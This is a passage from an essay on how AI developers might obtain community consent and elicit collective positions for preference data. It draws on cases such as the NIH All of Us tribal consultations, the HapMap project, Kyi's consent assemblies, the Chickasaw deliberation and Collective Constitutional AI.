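McNealy and Doerr describe people for whom a tribal veto would be hard to justify. Some identify with a community without being formal members, some reject its government, and others have interests that conflict with those of its representatives. The suggestion that the council state an official position and then let individuals choose deals with most of these cases, because citizens learn what the council thinks and why but can still agree to take part.

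For preference data, it helps to separate consent to use a person's answers from permission to use the tribe's name. A Navajo software engineer in Seattle can rate responses about cooking or tax law like anyone else, and can give a personal opinion on Navajo ceremonies. The engineer can consent to the use of those answers, but that doesn't entitle a developer to label them "Navajo preferences", because the nation as a whole controls the use of its name. This rule is incomplete, because answers about particular ceremonies may identify the nation even without the label.

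### How the All of Us dispute ended

NIH tried something similar in its All of Us Research Program, which aims to gather health data and DNA from at least one million people. In 2018 the program drew criticism for recruiting in cities with large Native populations without consulting tribes. A working group set out options for collaboration in a report for the program (All of Us Research Program, 2018). The program also planned to consult tribal leaders, and formal consultation began in 2019.

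According to the All of Us Research Program's *2023 Tribal Consultation Report*, the programme promised in 2021 not to recruit on tribal land without the tribe's permission, and not to give researchers a participant's tribal affiliation without that tribe's agreement. Participants who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native had from March to September 2021 to withdraw before researchers could see their data. The programme then planned to release the data, but in 2022 two federal tribal advisory committees urged it to wait for a better review process.

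NIH held another consultation, online, in September 2023. Some tribal leaders had registered, but no elected leader attended. The programme received two letters, one from an elected leader on behalf of a tribe and one from an inter-tribal organisation. The United South and Eastern Tribes Sovereignty Protection Fund (USET SPF), an inter-tribal body, had complained in 2020 that the programme's draft commitments did too little to protect tribal nations, as opposed to individuals. In its *Comments to NIH re All of Us Research Program* (2023), USET SPF credited NIH with several changes but called the new consultation questions "inappropriate" because NIH had not yet dealt with the earlier sovereignty issues.

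NIH went ahead, added Native members to its oversight boards, and wrote *Respectful Research Involving American Indian and Alaska Native (AI/AN) Populations* (2025), a policy that acknowledges early "missteps" and forbids researchers to work out which tribes participants belong to. In February 2025 it released a dataset of 633,547 people. According to the All of Us Research Program, 26,728 of them (4.2%) identified themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native.

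NIH ended the argument over the data by making a decision, without reaching a settlement. *Working with All of Us data*, the All of Us Research Program's guidance for researchers, says the programme has no formal partnership with any tribe. It calls approval from every tribe unfeasible, partly because some tribes have no review board and partly because the programme lacks the resources to track each participant's tribe. The second reason is not very convincing, since the programme's survey invites participants to type in the name of their tribe. The answers may not match formal membership, but they would at least have shown which tribal governments to approach first.

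A letter from one of 574 tribes can't count as agreement by the rest. In its defence, the programme withheld the data for years, and the participants had volunteered. It presents the release as honouring their wish to help their communities.

The argument over blood samples is still open. Denny and Schully (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery Through Partnered Research Studies with All of Us*, told NIH's tribal advisers that the All of Us programme would keep Native participants' samples out of the first round of outside studies until it had suitable feedback. They conceded that "without Tribal endorsement, program legitimacy suffers". The programme scheduled a 45-minute listening session with urban Indian organisations for April 2026, which their national council, NCUIH, announced in *Listening Session* (2026). NIH (2026) then invited tribal leaders to a 90-minute in-person consultation on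 17 August, with written comments due a month later. As of December 2026, no decision appears to have followed.

The release also had a scientific weakness, because findings from its 26,728 people may not apply to Native Americans as a whole. The programme's guidance reports that its Native participants differ substantially from people in datasets provided by tribes on tribal land, including in income, access to health care and cultural practices. A developer that recruited tribal members through an online platform would probably face the same problem.

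### Labels, overlapping groups and dissent

The All of Us label "American Indian or Alaska Native" includes people whom no tribe could represent. Anyone can choose it on the survey, which lists Aztec and Mayan among its examples, and the programme does not check tribal enrolment. The programme cites an older figure of 4.1 million Americans who identify this way, about twice the number now enrolled in tribes. A "Native American: yes" column in a preference dataset is the same kind of label. It records how raters describe themselves, but they have not authorised anyone to speak for the category or agreed to speak for it themselves.

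People also belong to several groups at once. A rater might be Māori, Catholic and a nurse, and if a body from each group could veto any of her answers, she could end up unable to contribute any. It seems more workable to decide who has authority by the subject of the question. Her tribe would have a say over a dataset about Māori burial customs, and the church over one that claims to state Catholic doctrine, but neither would have a say over her opinion of a recipe. Some questions, such as those about a Catholic funeral on tribal land, will fall under two authorities. The developer would then need both to agree or have to leave the question out.

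Even the right body may not reflect its members. Anderson, Meher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Stakes for Past, Present, and Prospective Tuberculosis Isolate Research*, tried to account for this when they studied how Māori, Afghan and Pacific communities in New Zealand felt about research on tuberculosis bacteria taken from patients. Community leaders advised on whom to invite, but the researchers did not rely on the leaders' views alone. They met Māori elders and young adults separately, held separate focus groups for Pacific men and women, and matched interviewers to Afghan participants by gender.

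The participants themselves questioned who had the right to speak. Two female Māori elders worried that so few elders were discussing something so important. A Pacific participant pointed out that the wider community had not elected anyone to take part, and promised to report back to them. Communities also differed over who should decide how samples are used. Afghan participants were largely content to leave this to doctors and researchers, while Māori participants wanted consent to cover each specific use.

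With only 30 participants, eight of them Māori, the study can't show how often leaders and members disagree. On one central question, whether the bacteria carry a life force because they have been in a human body, the elders and many of the young adults agreed. The study still suggests an easy precaution. A developer can hold separate meetings for women and for young people before it accepts a leader's answer, and can ask the people at each meeting who else should be there. It should record disagreement without naming the dissenters, who may have to go on living with the people they contradicted.

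### Online communities as partners

Online communities might avoid some of these difficulties, because many already have rules, moderators and places to argue about both. In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI researchers partner with these communities. They criticize existing participatory projects for "value illegitimacy", meaning that participants often don't represent everyone affected and meet outside the settings where the group normally makes its decisions.

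An online community, in their sense, has a shared identity and norms. The users of ChatGPT don't qualify, and paid raters on a crowdsourcing platform usually don't either, but a forum for software developers can. Zent and colleagues favour a middle scale, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of members, at which people still share enough context to work out a compromise. Their method has three parts:

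- Researchers begin with the community's rules, wikis and guides, which serve as a stand-in for early consultation.
- Members discuss the model's behaviour in the places where they already debate how to run the community.
- What members learn from the model goes back into their written rules, and researchers update the model to match.

One of their invented examples shows how discussion could improve on a vote. Members of a mental health forum are unhappy with an automatic filter that removes posts by topic. Some care most about safety, others about honest accounts of illness. They cannot agree on which topics are harmful, but after discussion they settle on a rule of "warn, don't remove" for posts about past struggles and immediate removal for posts that encourage harmful behaviour now. Researchers who only asked members to choose between safety and openness would have missed this rule.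 The rule is also a collective preference in the strict sense, provided that members accept the discussion as a fair way to decide.

Such communities can also refuse research, a power Zent and colleagues insist on. They cite the forum r/changemyview, where researchers ran an unauthorised experiment with AI-generated comments. The forum has since published research guidelines, which Zent and colleagues followed, and they asked the moderators to review their plans before starting work on the paper.

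However, the proposal has not been trialled, and its scenarios of researchers working with communities are hypothetical. Its riskiest part is using written rules in place of consultation, because members wrote most of those rules to keep a forum running, and they may offer little guidance on what an AI model should do elsewhere. Zent and colleagues acknowledge that not all such rules emerge democratically, and that discussion may amplify the views of organisers and active members while leaving out "lurkers", who read but rarely post. They also accept that some communities are unsuitable, for example because members hardly work together or have no custom of discussing decisions.

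Online communities are easy to leave, which can hide disagreement. Suppose a forum of 10,000 people adopts a rule by 60% to 40%, and half of the losing side then leaves. The remaining 8,000 members support the rule by 75% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer who arrives a year later will see much more agreement than there was at the vote. Members of a tribe or village usually find it harder to leave, so their disagreements are more likely to remain visible.

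The proposal therefore seems sound for models that a community will use in its own space. Members of a diabetes forum can decide how an assistant should behave there, but they have no authority over how a general-purpose model talks to everyone with diabetes, most of whom have never visited the forum.

### Signs that the wrong body was asked

Some mistakes become visible only after a developer has started talking to a group's supposed representatives. These signs should make it stop and look again:

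- Nobody can say what would have happened if the body had refused.
- The people with formal authority did not attend or reply, and the developer treats their silence as agreement.
- Those who took part keep saying that someone else should have been in the room.
- The body is answering for people or subjects outside its remit, as when a forum's moderators speak for everyone with a disease.
- The developer chose the representatives itself, or replaced them after an unwelcome answer.
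- Members first hear of the agreement from the press or from the model.
- Women, young people or members living elsewhere give very different answers in private, and the representatives cannot explain the difference in terms those members accept.

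## Asking the community's permission before collection

Once a developer has found people who can speak for a community, it has to decide how much power to give their answer. Genetic researchers have used the word "engagement" for everything from an open house to a tribal council's veto.

### From dialogue to partnership

Sharp and Foster (2000), in *Involving Study Populations in the Review of Genetic Research*, tried to move the argument over community review forward by separating the forms it can take. Each of the four has something to be said for it:

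- *Dialogue*: researchers and members talk about the study without having to reach a decision. It costs little and suits people who live far apart or have no organisation.
- *Consultation*: researchers present a plan and ask for views, but keep the final say. Members can point out risks that outsiders would miss, even if nobody has the authority to consent for the group.
- *Formal approval*: a recognised body can stop the study. This protects a community even when researchers find its reasons unconvincing.
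- *Partnership*: members help to choose the question, run the study and interpret the results. They can change what researchers ask, whereas a request for approval usually arrives with the question already fixed.

Consulting a community can improve a study even when the researchers give up no power. Natri describes a biobank at the Marshfield Clinic in the United States that set up a 19-member advisory group and held focus groups, including some with people who had declined to donate. Participants worried about discrimination, so the biobank put more emphasis on data security, but the researchers kept complete control over the design.

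NIH's *Points to Consider When Planning a Genetic Study* recommends that researchers consider consulting named populations, but stresses that no federal rule requires consultation and that it is not the same as consent. It describes community consent as an unreasonable goal for most American communities, with tribes as the main exception. Its best argument for consulting anyway is the sickle cell screening of the 1970s, which began without meaningful discussion with African Americans. Carriers of the trait then faced discrimination from insurers and employers.

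A community partner can have less power than a council with a veto. Natri mentions an autism genetics initiative whose 28-member working group included two autistic people, who could join every discussion and still be outvoted every time. Similarly, a developer that invites two chapel members onto its design team still needs the chapel's approval before it releases a model that represents the chapel's views.

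### How the HapMap approached three communities

The HapMap's planners could have used samples from almost any African and Asian populations, so they chose communities on ethical and practical grounds. In Ibadan, Nigeria, researchers already had a trusting relationship with the Yoruba community of Aba Alamu. In Beijing, they chose the residential community of Beijing Normal University, where people from nearly every province lived together and many were familiar with research. In Tokyo, they went to five communities that were used to recruitment for medical studies. People in all these places were fairly likely to agree. The fourth set of samples came from Utah donors who had given blood in 1980 and renewed their consent.

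Teams of geneticists, ethicists and social scientists held discussions in each place before asking anyone for blood. They used interviews and focus groups, and in Ibadan also town meetings and a survey. Local custom there required them to consult community leaders first. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Ethical and Community Issues Raised by the International HapMap Project*, people could raise concerns about themselves, their families and the wider population, and each community had a say in how researchers would label its samples. Researchers then sought individual consent, using a common template adapted to local culture and submitted to local ethics committees.

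Contact with each community continued after collection through an advisory group that dealt with the Coriell Institute, the New Jersey repository that stores the samples. Every quarter, Coriell was to report who had received samples, for what kind of research, and which papers had resulted. It also promised to consult the group about any questionable use, and the group could ask for the samples back. The project cost about $120 million, and Coriell offered each site up to $1,000 a year for expenses.

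The planners called all this community engagement, or "public consultation" in Japan, and were clear that it wasn't community consent. But they said they would have collected nothing from a community with significant opposition. None of the three communities tested this promise, so it is hard to know how much opposition would have counted as significant, or who would have judged it. The clearest refusal came from most of the American Indian health research leaders at the 2003 meeting, who suggested reconsidering once it was clearer whether such research would benefit their people.

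### What the consultation cost

The laboratories that analysed the DNA did not receive all the samples until more than a year and a half after the official launch. In the meantime they worked mostly on the Utah samples, which changed the scientific plan and made the analysis more expensive. It also risked giving the impression that people of European descent had priority.

The communities also lost time for consultation. In Nigeria, ethics committees took more than six months to approve the study, which left less time for meetings before collection. The SARS epidemic forced the Chinese team to fit its activities into a shorter period. In Japan, a funder worried that the project would run for over a year without studying any Japanese samples, and the team streamlined its consultation. Writing in 2004, the planners could not yet say whether greater public trust would justify the effort.

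An AI developer may replace its model several times in 18 months, so it would find such a delay even harder to accept. It could reduce much of the pressure to rush the community's decision by keeping the community's data out of any scheduled release. It could then release the general model on time and add the community's preferences to a later version if the community agreed.

### Two permissions, and what happens when they conflict

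Research with Indigenous peoples increasingly follows a stricter rule, which requires permission from the community first and then from each individual. *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples* (Cohen, McWhirter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 186 papers and recommends getting collective consent even before applying to a national ethics committee. This consent can be a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that sets out the researchers' duties. *Community engagement strategies for genomic studies in Africa* reports that several teams there also sought local leaders' permission before approaching individuals. Custom required this, and the leaders could also explain values that might affect the research.

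The order matters for preference data because a refusal that comes after collection is too late to keep restricted subjects from the collector.

A community's permission does not oblige any member to take part. It is harder to decide what to do when a member wants to take part after the community has refused.

The argument for letting the community's refusal stand is that the data also describe people who said no. If willing members can always override the refusal, it may have no effect. In the earlier example of 650 adults, about 585 objected to an assistant describing their burial customs. The 65 or so who didn't object are enough to fill a sample of 60, so the developer would still get a dataset, but it would contain only the minority's view.

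The argument for letting members take part after their leaders refuse is that adults may speak about their own lives, and that leaders sometimes refuse in order to keep dissent quiet. Suppose a church council rejects a project on attitudes to women preaching. A woman in the church may want to take part because she disagrees with the council. A veto would let the council control whether she can share her opinions with the project, as well as whether the project can use the church's name.

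Neither argument holds in every case. As with the Navajo engineer, the refusal should cover the use of the church's name but not the church member's personal opinions. If her answers would disclose knowledge that the community entrusts only to certain people, such as the details of a closed ceremony, the refusal should cover those answers too, because the knowledge isn't hers alone. Somebody still has to decide which knowledge is restricted, and a council could say that almost anything is. A developer might reasonably ask the council to list the restricted subjects before recruitment starts, without describing their content.

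### What a community needs to know

A developer can't rely on members to ask the right questions about a reward model, since most will never have heard of one. Before the community decides, the developer should explain at least the following:

1. *The task.* Members should see real prompts and pairs of responses, including the most offensive ones that raters might meet.
2. *The models.* Which model will learn from the answers, who will run it, and will anyone be able to download it? Will the developer keep the reward model and use it to train others?
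3. *The uses.* What may the model do in the community's name, and which uses does the developer rule out?
4. *The money and the buyers.* Who is paying, who will receive the data, and may they sell them or pass them on? What happens if another company buys the developer?
5. *The limits.* The developer may pool the answers with those of thousands of other people, who could outvote the community. The model may still get the community wrong, and removing the data later may not remove their influence.
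6. *The effect of a no.* The developer should say what it will do if the community refuses, and admit that existing models will go on imitating the community either way.
7. *What is still open.* If the developer has already settled the prompts, the label and the uses, it is offering a choice between yes and no and should say so.

For a Welsh chapel, the third item might read: "The assistant will help members plan funerals. It will not tell outsiders what the chapel believes." A vague promise to "improve AI for Welsh speakers" would allow both uses.

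There is little evidence on how best to explain research to people when asking for their consent. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* (Fitzpatrick, Martiniuk and colleagues, 2016) found 56 relevant publications, of which only five evaluated the consent process. In one small Australian study, Aboriginal mothers preferred to have a doctor explain the research using a flip chart with pictures, with an Aboriginal researcher present. In a Navajo study, people found a translated standard form repetitive and untrustworthy, and it discouraged them from taking part. Elders of the Alexis Nakota Sioux Nation in Canada found it insulting to be asked for a signature after they had accepted a ceremonial offering of tobacco, so the researchers switched to recording oral consent.

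For preference data, a demonstration would probably work better than any consent form. The developer could let people at a community meeting question a model before and after training on a few dozen invented preferences, so that they see what their answers can change. It should then give the community time to discuss the plan without the developer in the room, and put any conditions in a written agreement. It should invite individuals to take part only after that, and give them a private way to decline so that neither the developer nor their own leaders can pressure them.

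### Collection that no ethics board reviews

Often nobody will make a developer do any of this. A university team with federal money that pays churchgoers to compare responses would normally have to go through its ethics office. Several common ways of getting preference data fall outside American ethics review altogether:

- A company uses its own money and staff to collect ratings for its own product.
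- An app records which answers its users like or dislike, under terms they accepted when they signed up.
- A developer reuses a public dataset with no names in it.
- A model produces the judgements while imitating members of the community, so there is no human subject to protect.

Imitated judgements worry communities for good reason, because a developer can attach the group's name to them without contacting a single member.

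A tribe's jurisdiction over research on its land does not depend on the federal research rules. It is less clear how that jurisdiction applies to a member who rates AI responses at home on the reservation for a company in another state. A careful developer would ask the tribe's permission rather than wait for a court to decide.

### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies to bring in outside scrutiny where individual consent is weak or impossible. A company or regulator would ask for a decision on a use of data, and a neutral organiser, such as the national data protection authority, would run the process. The proposal is modelled on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers invite roughly 10,000 to 30,000 people and select 30 to 200 of the volunteers by lot, balancing the panel by age, gender and other traits. A consent assembly would issue a recommendation only if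 at least 75% of its members agreed.

In the scenario about generative AI, a start-up wants to buy photos that people uploaded to several websites years ago. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before they could have foreseen image generators. The panel includes people who never used the sites, since they may appear in other people's photos. Women and racialized people also meet in their own assembly. The panel refuses, but Kyi and colleagues wrote that ending themselves, so it isn't evidence of how a real panel would decide.

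The proposal conflicts with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Where a company relies on consent, the law requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A panel's decision isn't the specific choice of each person whose data would be used, even though a panel can study the question far more thoroughly than someone clicking through a cookie notice. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a panel could set a recommended default, which individuals then accept or change, or that lawmakers could one day make assembly decisions a separate legal basis for using data. A default that applies to everyone who stays silent would still be a problem, because unambiguous consent requires an affirmative act.

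Preference data largely avoid this conflict because a developer that hires raters knows who they are, whereas the websites in the scenario can't trace everyone in the photos. An assembly could therefore give collective permission and each rater could give individual permission, probably without changing the law. But a national panel has no authority to give permission for a chapel or a tribe. For genetic data from a particular ethnic group, Kyi and colleagues themselves suggest that the community govern the data.

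The rules would also need tightening. After a refusal, a company may submit a revised proposal to a new panel. If each panel had a one-in-five chance of agreeing, a company that tried five times would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). It would help to impose a waiting period and require the company to tell the new panel about earlier refusals. The rules also don't say what happens when a panel splits 60 to 40. If the process is meant to establish consent, anything below 75% in favour should count as a refusal.

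### How token consultation shows itself

The number of meetings is a poor guide to whether a consultation was real. *Strengthening stakeholder engagement through ethics review in biomedical HIV prevention trials* quotes international guidelines from 2016 that ask researchers to involve communities in an "early and sustained manner", which researchers can fail to do even if they talk to many people.

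Low opposition to a project is weak evidence of good consultation. Before Iceland created a national health database, the public discussion included about 100 radio and television programmes and several town meetings. Godard, Marshall and colleagues (2004), in *Strategies for Consulting with the Community*, report that a survey then found 75% support and a later poll 90%, though opponents called the later poll misleading. The database would include people's medical records unless they opted out, and 20,426 had done so by June 2003. That is about 8% of the 270,000 people it could have covered, which is consistent with 90% support. But people who objected had no forum in which to change the plan, so they could only opt out. In Estonia, where the public had no such forum either, only 6% opposed a similar database.

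Another warning sign is that the people running a consultation see it as a way to recruit. Natri cites a study of six American biobanks in which many staff saw community engagement as a tool for education and recruitment.

The most useful field evidence comes from Kilifi in Kenya, where a research centre planned to take blood from 12,000 infants to study genes and severe childhood diseases. Marsh, Kamuya and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences with community engagement and informed consent in a genetic cohort study*, analysed records of 40 public meetings with about 8,000 people, and of 70 smaller ones with religious leaders and village elders. People asked most about the heel prick for drawing blood, which was unfamiliar but carried very little risk. Some feared that it would leave children unable to walk. Staff also explained that the centre would store samples for future research, but nobody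 asked about this, although it is the part that ethicists argue about most.

Marsh and colleagues think people probably said nothing about storage because they hadn't recognised it as an issue, rather than because they approved of it. They also note that the meetings weren't designed to explore it. They had helped to run the consultation, so they had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. In a consultation about preference data, people would probably ask about the offensive prompts and overlook the reward model that the developer keeps afterwards.

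The confusion grew worse because the study tested the infants for sickle cell disease and a clinic treated affected children free of charge. Some people took the whole project for a health check. Field workers, who felt under pressure to recruit quickly, often talked more about the test than about the genetic research. A developer that offers a community a free chatbot in its own language could easily cause the same confusion, with members agreeing to the chatbot and hardly noticing the data collection.

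The chiefs also heard about the study only after ethics committees had approved it. They suggested telling families when a child carried the sickle cell gene without having the disease. Staff raised the risks of stigma and of revealing that a man was not the child's father, and the plan did not change. These were good reasons, but the chiefs had little room to change a plan that was already approved. The field workers had more influence. Four months into recruitment, they rewrote the information sheet and consent form in Kiswahili, and the ethics committees approved the new version.

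A developer collecting a community's preferences could check with little effort whether people understood what they were told at its meetings. A week later, someone who doesn't work for the developer could ask a few attendees what will happen to their answers once the project ends. If they can describe the free chatbot but can't say who will keep the data, the developer should hold the meetings again before it asks for a decision.

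## Eliciting a group's position instead of a sum of answers

A community that has agreed to take part still has to work out what it wants. A developer can ask individuals to rate answers, or ask the group to discuss a question or approve written principles, and what the developer learns depends on the method.

| Method | Question for participants | What goes into the record | What is missing from it |
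|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings | Which of these answers do you prefer? | One choice per person and prompt, sometimes with a reason | Any answer nobody offered, and anything people would have agreed on after talking |
| Group deliberation | What should we accept, now that we have heard each other? | Arguments, conditions and often a final vote | The views of people who stayed away or kept quiet |
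| Approved principles | Can we accept this wording? | A text and how much support it had | How to apply the text to a particular case, or what to do when two principles conflict |

### Ratings and the answers nobody saw

Community Alignment is the largest open multilingual preference dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes the two separate studies it grew out of. In one, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India answered a survey by the polling company YouGov for Meta's project. In the other, 3,603 paid annotators in the same countries provided the dataset's 233,319 comparisons.

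In the survey, each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for help with writing or travel plans, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, one for each end of a scale of values and one for the middle. A Llama model supplied the fourth in its usual style. One scale ran from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. Another went from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as autonomy and tolerance.

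People's choices varied widely on both scales in every country. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 leading models from early 2025. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive, a range that matched only 41% of people's scores. This figure excludes every choice of the Llama answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, so they evidently liked the models' usual style more than the 41% suggests. Even with those choices included, many people in each country leaned towards survival values.

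Similar candidate answers hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose someone asks for comfort after a death, and some raters want an answer that speaks of faith while others don't. If all four candidates are secular, every rater has to pick a secular one, and the data record only which wording they prefer. When models generated four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time. For the other 85% of prompts, raters who wanted a traditional answer couldn't show it, and hiring more raters wouldn't have helped.

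Zhang and colleagues address this by having one model write all four answers together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. To test whether this variety affects training, they had an AI judge pick the most traditional answer in each set and trained models on its choices. The same judge then compared each trained model with the original, so a score of 50% means no change. With direct preference optimization, a common method that needs no separate reward model, a small Llama model scored 49% after training on independently generated answers from one model, 56% with answers from 21 models, and 81% with the deliberately varied answers. Because no humans made these choices, the experiment shows only what training can pick up from a set of candidates, not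 what a community wants.

A small community would need to go further, because even when the model is prompted for diverse answers, they may not differ on the points members disagree about. For a question about a chapel funeral, it might generate religious and secular answers when members actually disagree about whether to sing in Welsh or English. Members could write some of the candidate answers themselves, which would also let them keep restricted subjects out.

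Community Alignment still records individuals' opinions. Its instructions told annotators to rely "solely on your own opinion", and they did not discuss their choices with each other. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where opinions split, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that another well-known dataset, HelpSteer2, at first included only the average of its annotators' scores, which hid such splits. But Community Alignment's annotators gave separate opinions on each prompt rather than taking a position together. Even "the French preference" would be a doubtful label, because the value scales explained differences within countries but not between them. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset, built on a large international values survey, that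 also starts from individuals' answers.

### Ten hours of discussion in the Chickasaw Nation

A well-documented example of deliberation in genomics is a two-day forum held in Oklahoma in September 2018, described in *Deliberations About Genomic Research and Biobanks With Citizens of the Chickasaw Nation* (Reedy, Blanchard and colleagues, 2020). A university consortium designed the forum with the Chickasaw Nation's health department, and the nation's review board approved it.

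The organisers first advertised through the nation's health facilities. A Chickasaw research assistant then recruited at community centres in four places, to reach people from different parts of the 13-county territory. Sixteen people aged 25 to 74 came, and 15 returned for the second day. All of them knew the tribal health system and had some experience of health research, so people who avoid both were probably missing. The forum was about the size of the smallest citizens' panels, which Kyi and colleagues describe as having 15 people and lasting a day or two.

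An epidemiologist and the administrator of the tribal review board gave short talks and answered factual questions. If someone asked the speakers what was right, the organisers handed the question back to the group. Participants worked through invented scenarios in small groups. The organisers wrote the ideas on flip charts and had the participants check them.

On the first day, 15 of 16 participants judged that the potential benefits of genomic research outweighed the risks. On the second, 13 of 15 said the same about biobanks. Their support depended on Chickasaw leaders, researchers and citizens controlling the research and the stored data. A yes-or-no questionnaire would have recorded 87% support for biobanks but not this condition. Many worried much less about a biobank that belonged to the Chickasaw Nation. Others thought it might take money from other tribal programmes, so the group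 considered giving samples to outside biobanks under strict tribal rules. Some pointed out that tribal control might not protect them if the leadership changed.

The vote was not binding, and the Chickasaw Nation's government and review board kept the power to approve research. One purpose of the forum was to find out whether such events were useful to the nation. Reedy and colleagues acknowledge that such a small group could not fully represent the nation's citizens, and that the focus on genomics may have drawn attention away from more important health problems. The forum therefore produced informed advice, including a vote tally, that would still have needed the nation's approval to become its position.

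### Principles drafted from public input

*STELA* (2024) was an early attempt by Google DeepMind researchers to write rules for chatbots through group discussion. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues held eight online focus groups of four to six people, with 44 participants in total from four groups in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants rated six to nine chatbot conversations for appropriateness, discussed them for 90 minutes, and then rated them again anonymously.

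The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules. For example, one participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", so the researchers wrote a rule that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They then sorted these rules and several developers' rules by theme. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the labels in the STELA set and none in Anthropic's rules for its Claude models at the time. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the labels in the STELA set and 31% in Anthropic's.

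Outside experts checked that the rules reflected what people had said, but the participants never approved the wording. The four groups are also populations with no body that could adopt a position.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules they considered unworkable, which left 275 statements.

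Software sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A contains 70% of the voters and group B contains the rest. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement, it has 78.5% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement fails. Even 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other gives 0.72, just below the cut-off.

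*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly true, because the smaller group can block a rule it dislikes, though it can't get its own rule adopted without the larger group's support. A religious minority whose members are scattered across both groups can't even block a rule, since the software only identifies groups of people who vote alike on these statements.

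The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's document would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and not because of any view about how much agreement a rule should need. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, and they did not hold a vote on the finished text.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each document, using AI judgements of which answers fitted the principles better. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and they left the models to resolve conflicts between principles.

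### Developers' and researchers' work since 2025

OpenAI has since asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts, without reading the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Some of this agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

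The gaps were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models drafted changes to close them. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI had consulted the participants, but it did not check the proposals with them or seek their approval. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

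The same participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria as a dataset covering 986 prompts. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion against religious commentary unless the user asked for it and another in favor of relevant Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither criterion.

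In a follow-up with 982 people, the short version predicted the crowd's ranking of answers slightly better than the full one, putting 76% of pairs in the right order compared with 75%. A developer can't tell from these scores what a minority lost when the short version left out the conflicting criteria, because the test compares each version with the crowd's average ranking.

Other researchers use AI to help a group write its own statement. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers tested with a demographically representative UK sample. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes how the system wrote four statements meant to capture what a group of about five people had in common. Participants ranked these, then ranked revised versions and chose between the top-ranked statement from each round. Each question took about 15 minutes, and participants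 heard no expert testimony.

This is quick, and participants choose the final wording, but the drafts they choose from may already leave someone out. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order of contributions. *Deliberative Machines*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tries to counter this by searching for statements that suit even the least satisfied person as well as possible. Revel and Pénigaud recommend using such tools to discover where people might agree, but warn against letting them produce binding decisions. That seems right for a community with its own way of deciding, which can use the software to draft statements and then vote on them itself.

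### A record that other people can use

These projects leave behind votes, rankings and rules, but a developer who finds them two years later would have trouble working out who decided what, or how to get it changed. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful design for a better record, intended for national AI models and using Denmark as its example. It proposes marking each provision as *settled*, *contested* or *underdetermined* (deliberately left open by the group).

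Each contested provision includes a minority wording with the same standing as the main one, and states who proposed it and why. The same body drafts both wordings, because a separate drafter might write the minority version badly. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement over it survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and is shared by a recognisable part of the population.

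Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats on the deciding committee. This is some evidence that the process can resist sabotage, but not that real people would find it fair.

Two of their rules need changing for a small community. A single family's objection may be worth keeping, even if the family represents no wider group. A minority wording should include its supporters' reasons but not their names, since members know one another.

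The following record is for an invented Welsh chapel, Capel Nant-y-Wennol, with 140 adult members. All the details are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | May the chapel's AI assistant write prayers for a funeral? Members considered three options: write new prayers, suggest existing ones, or refer the family to the minister. |
| Position | It may suggest prayers from the chapel's own books. It should not compose new ones. Status: contested. |
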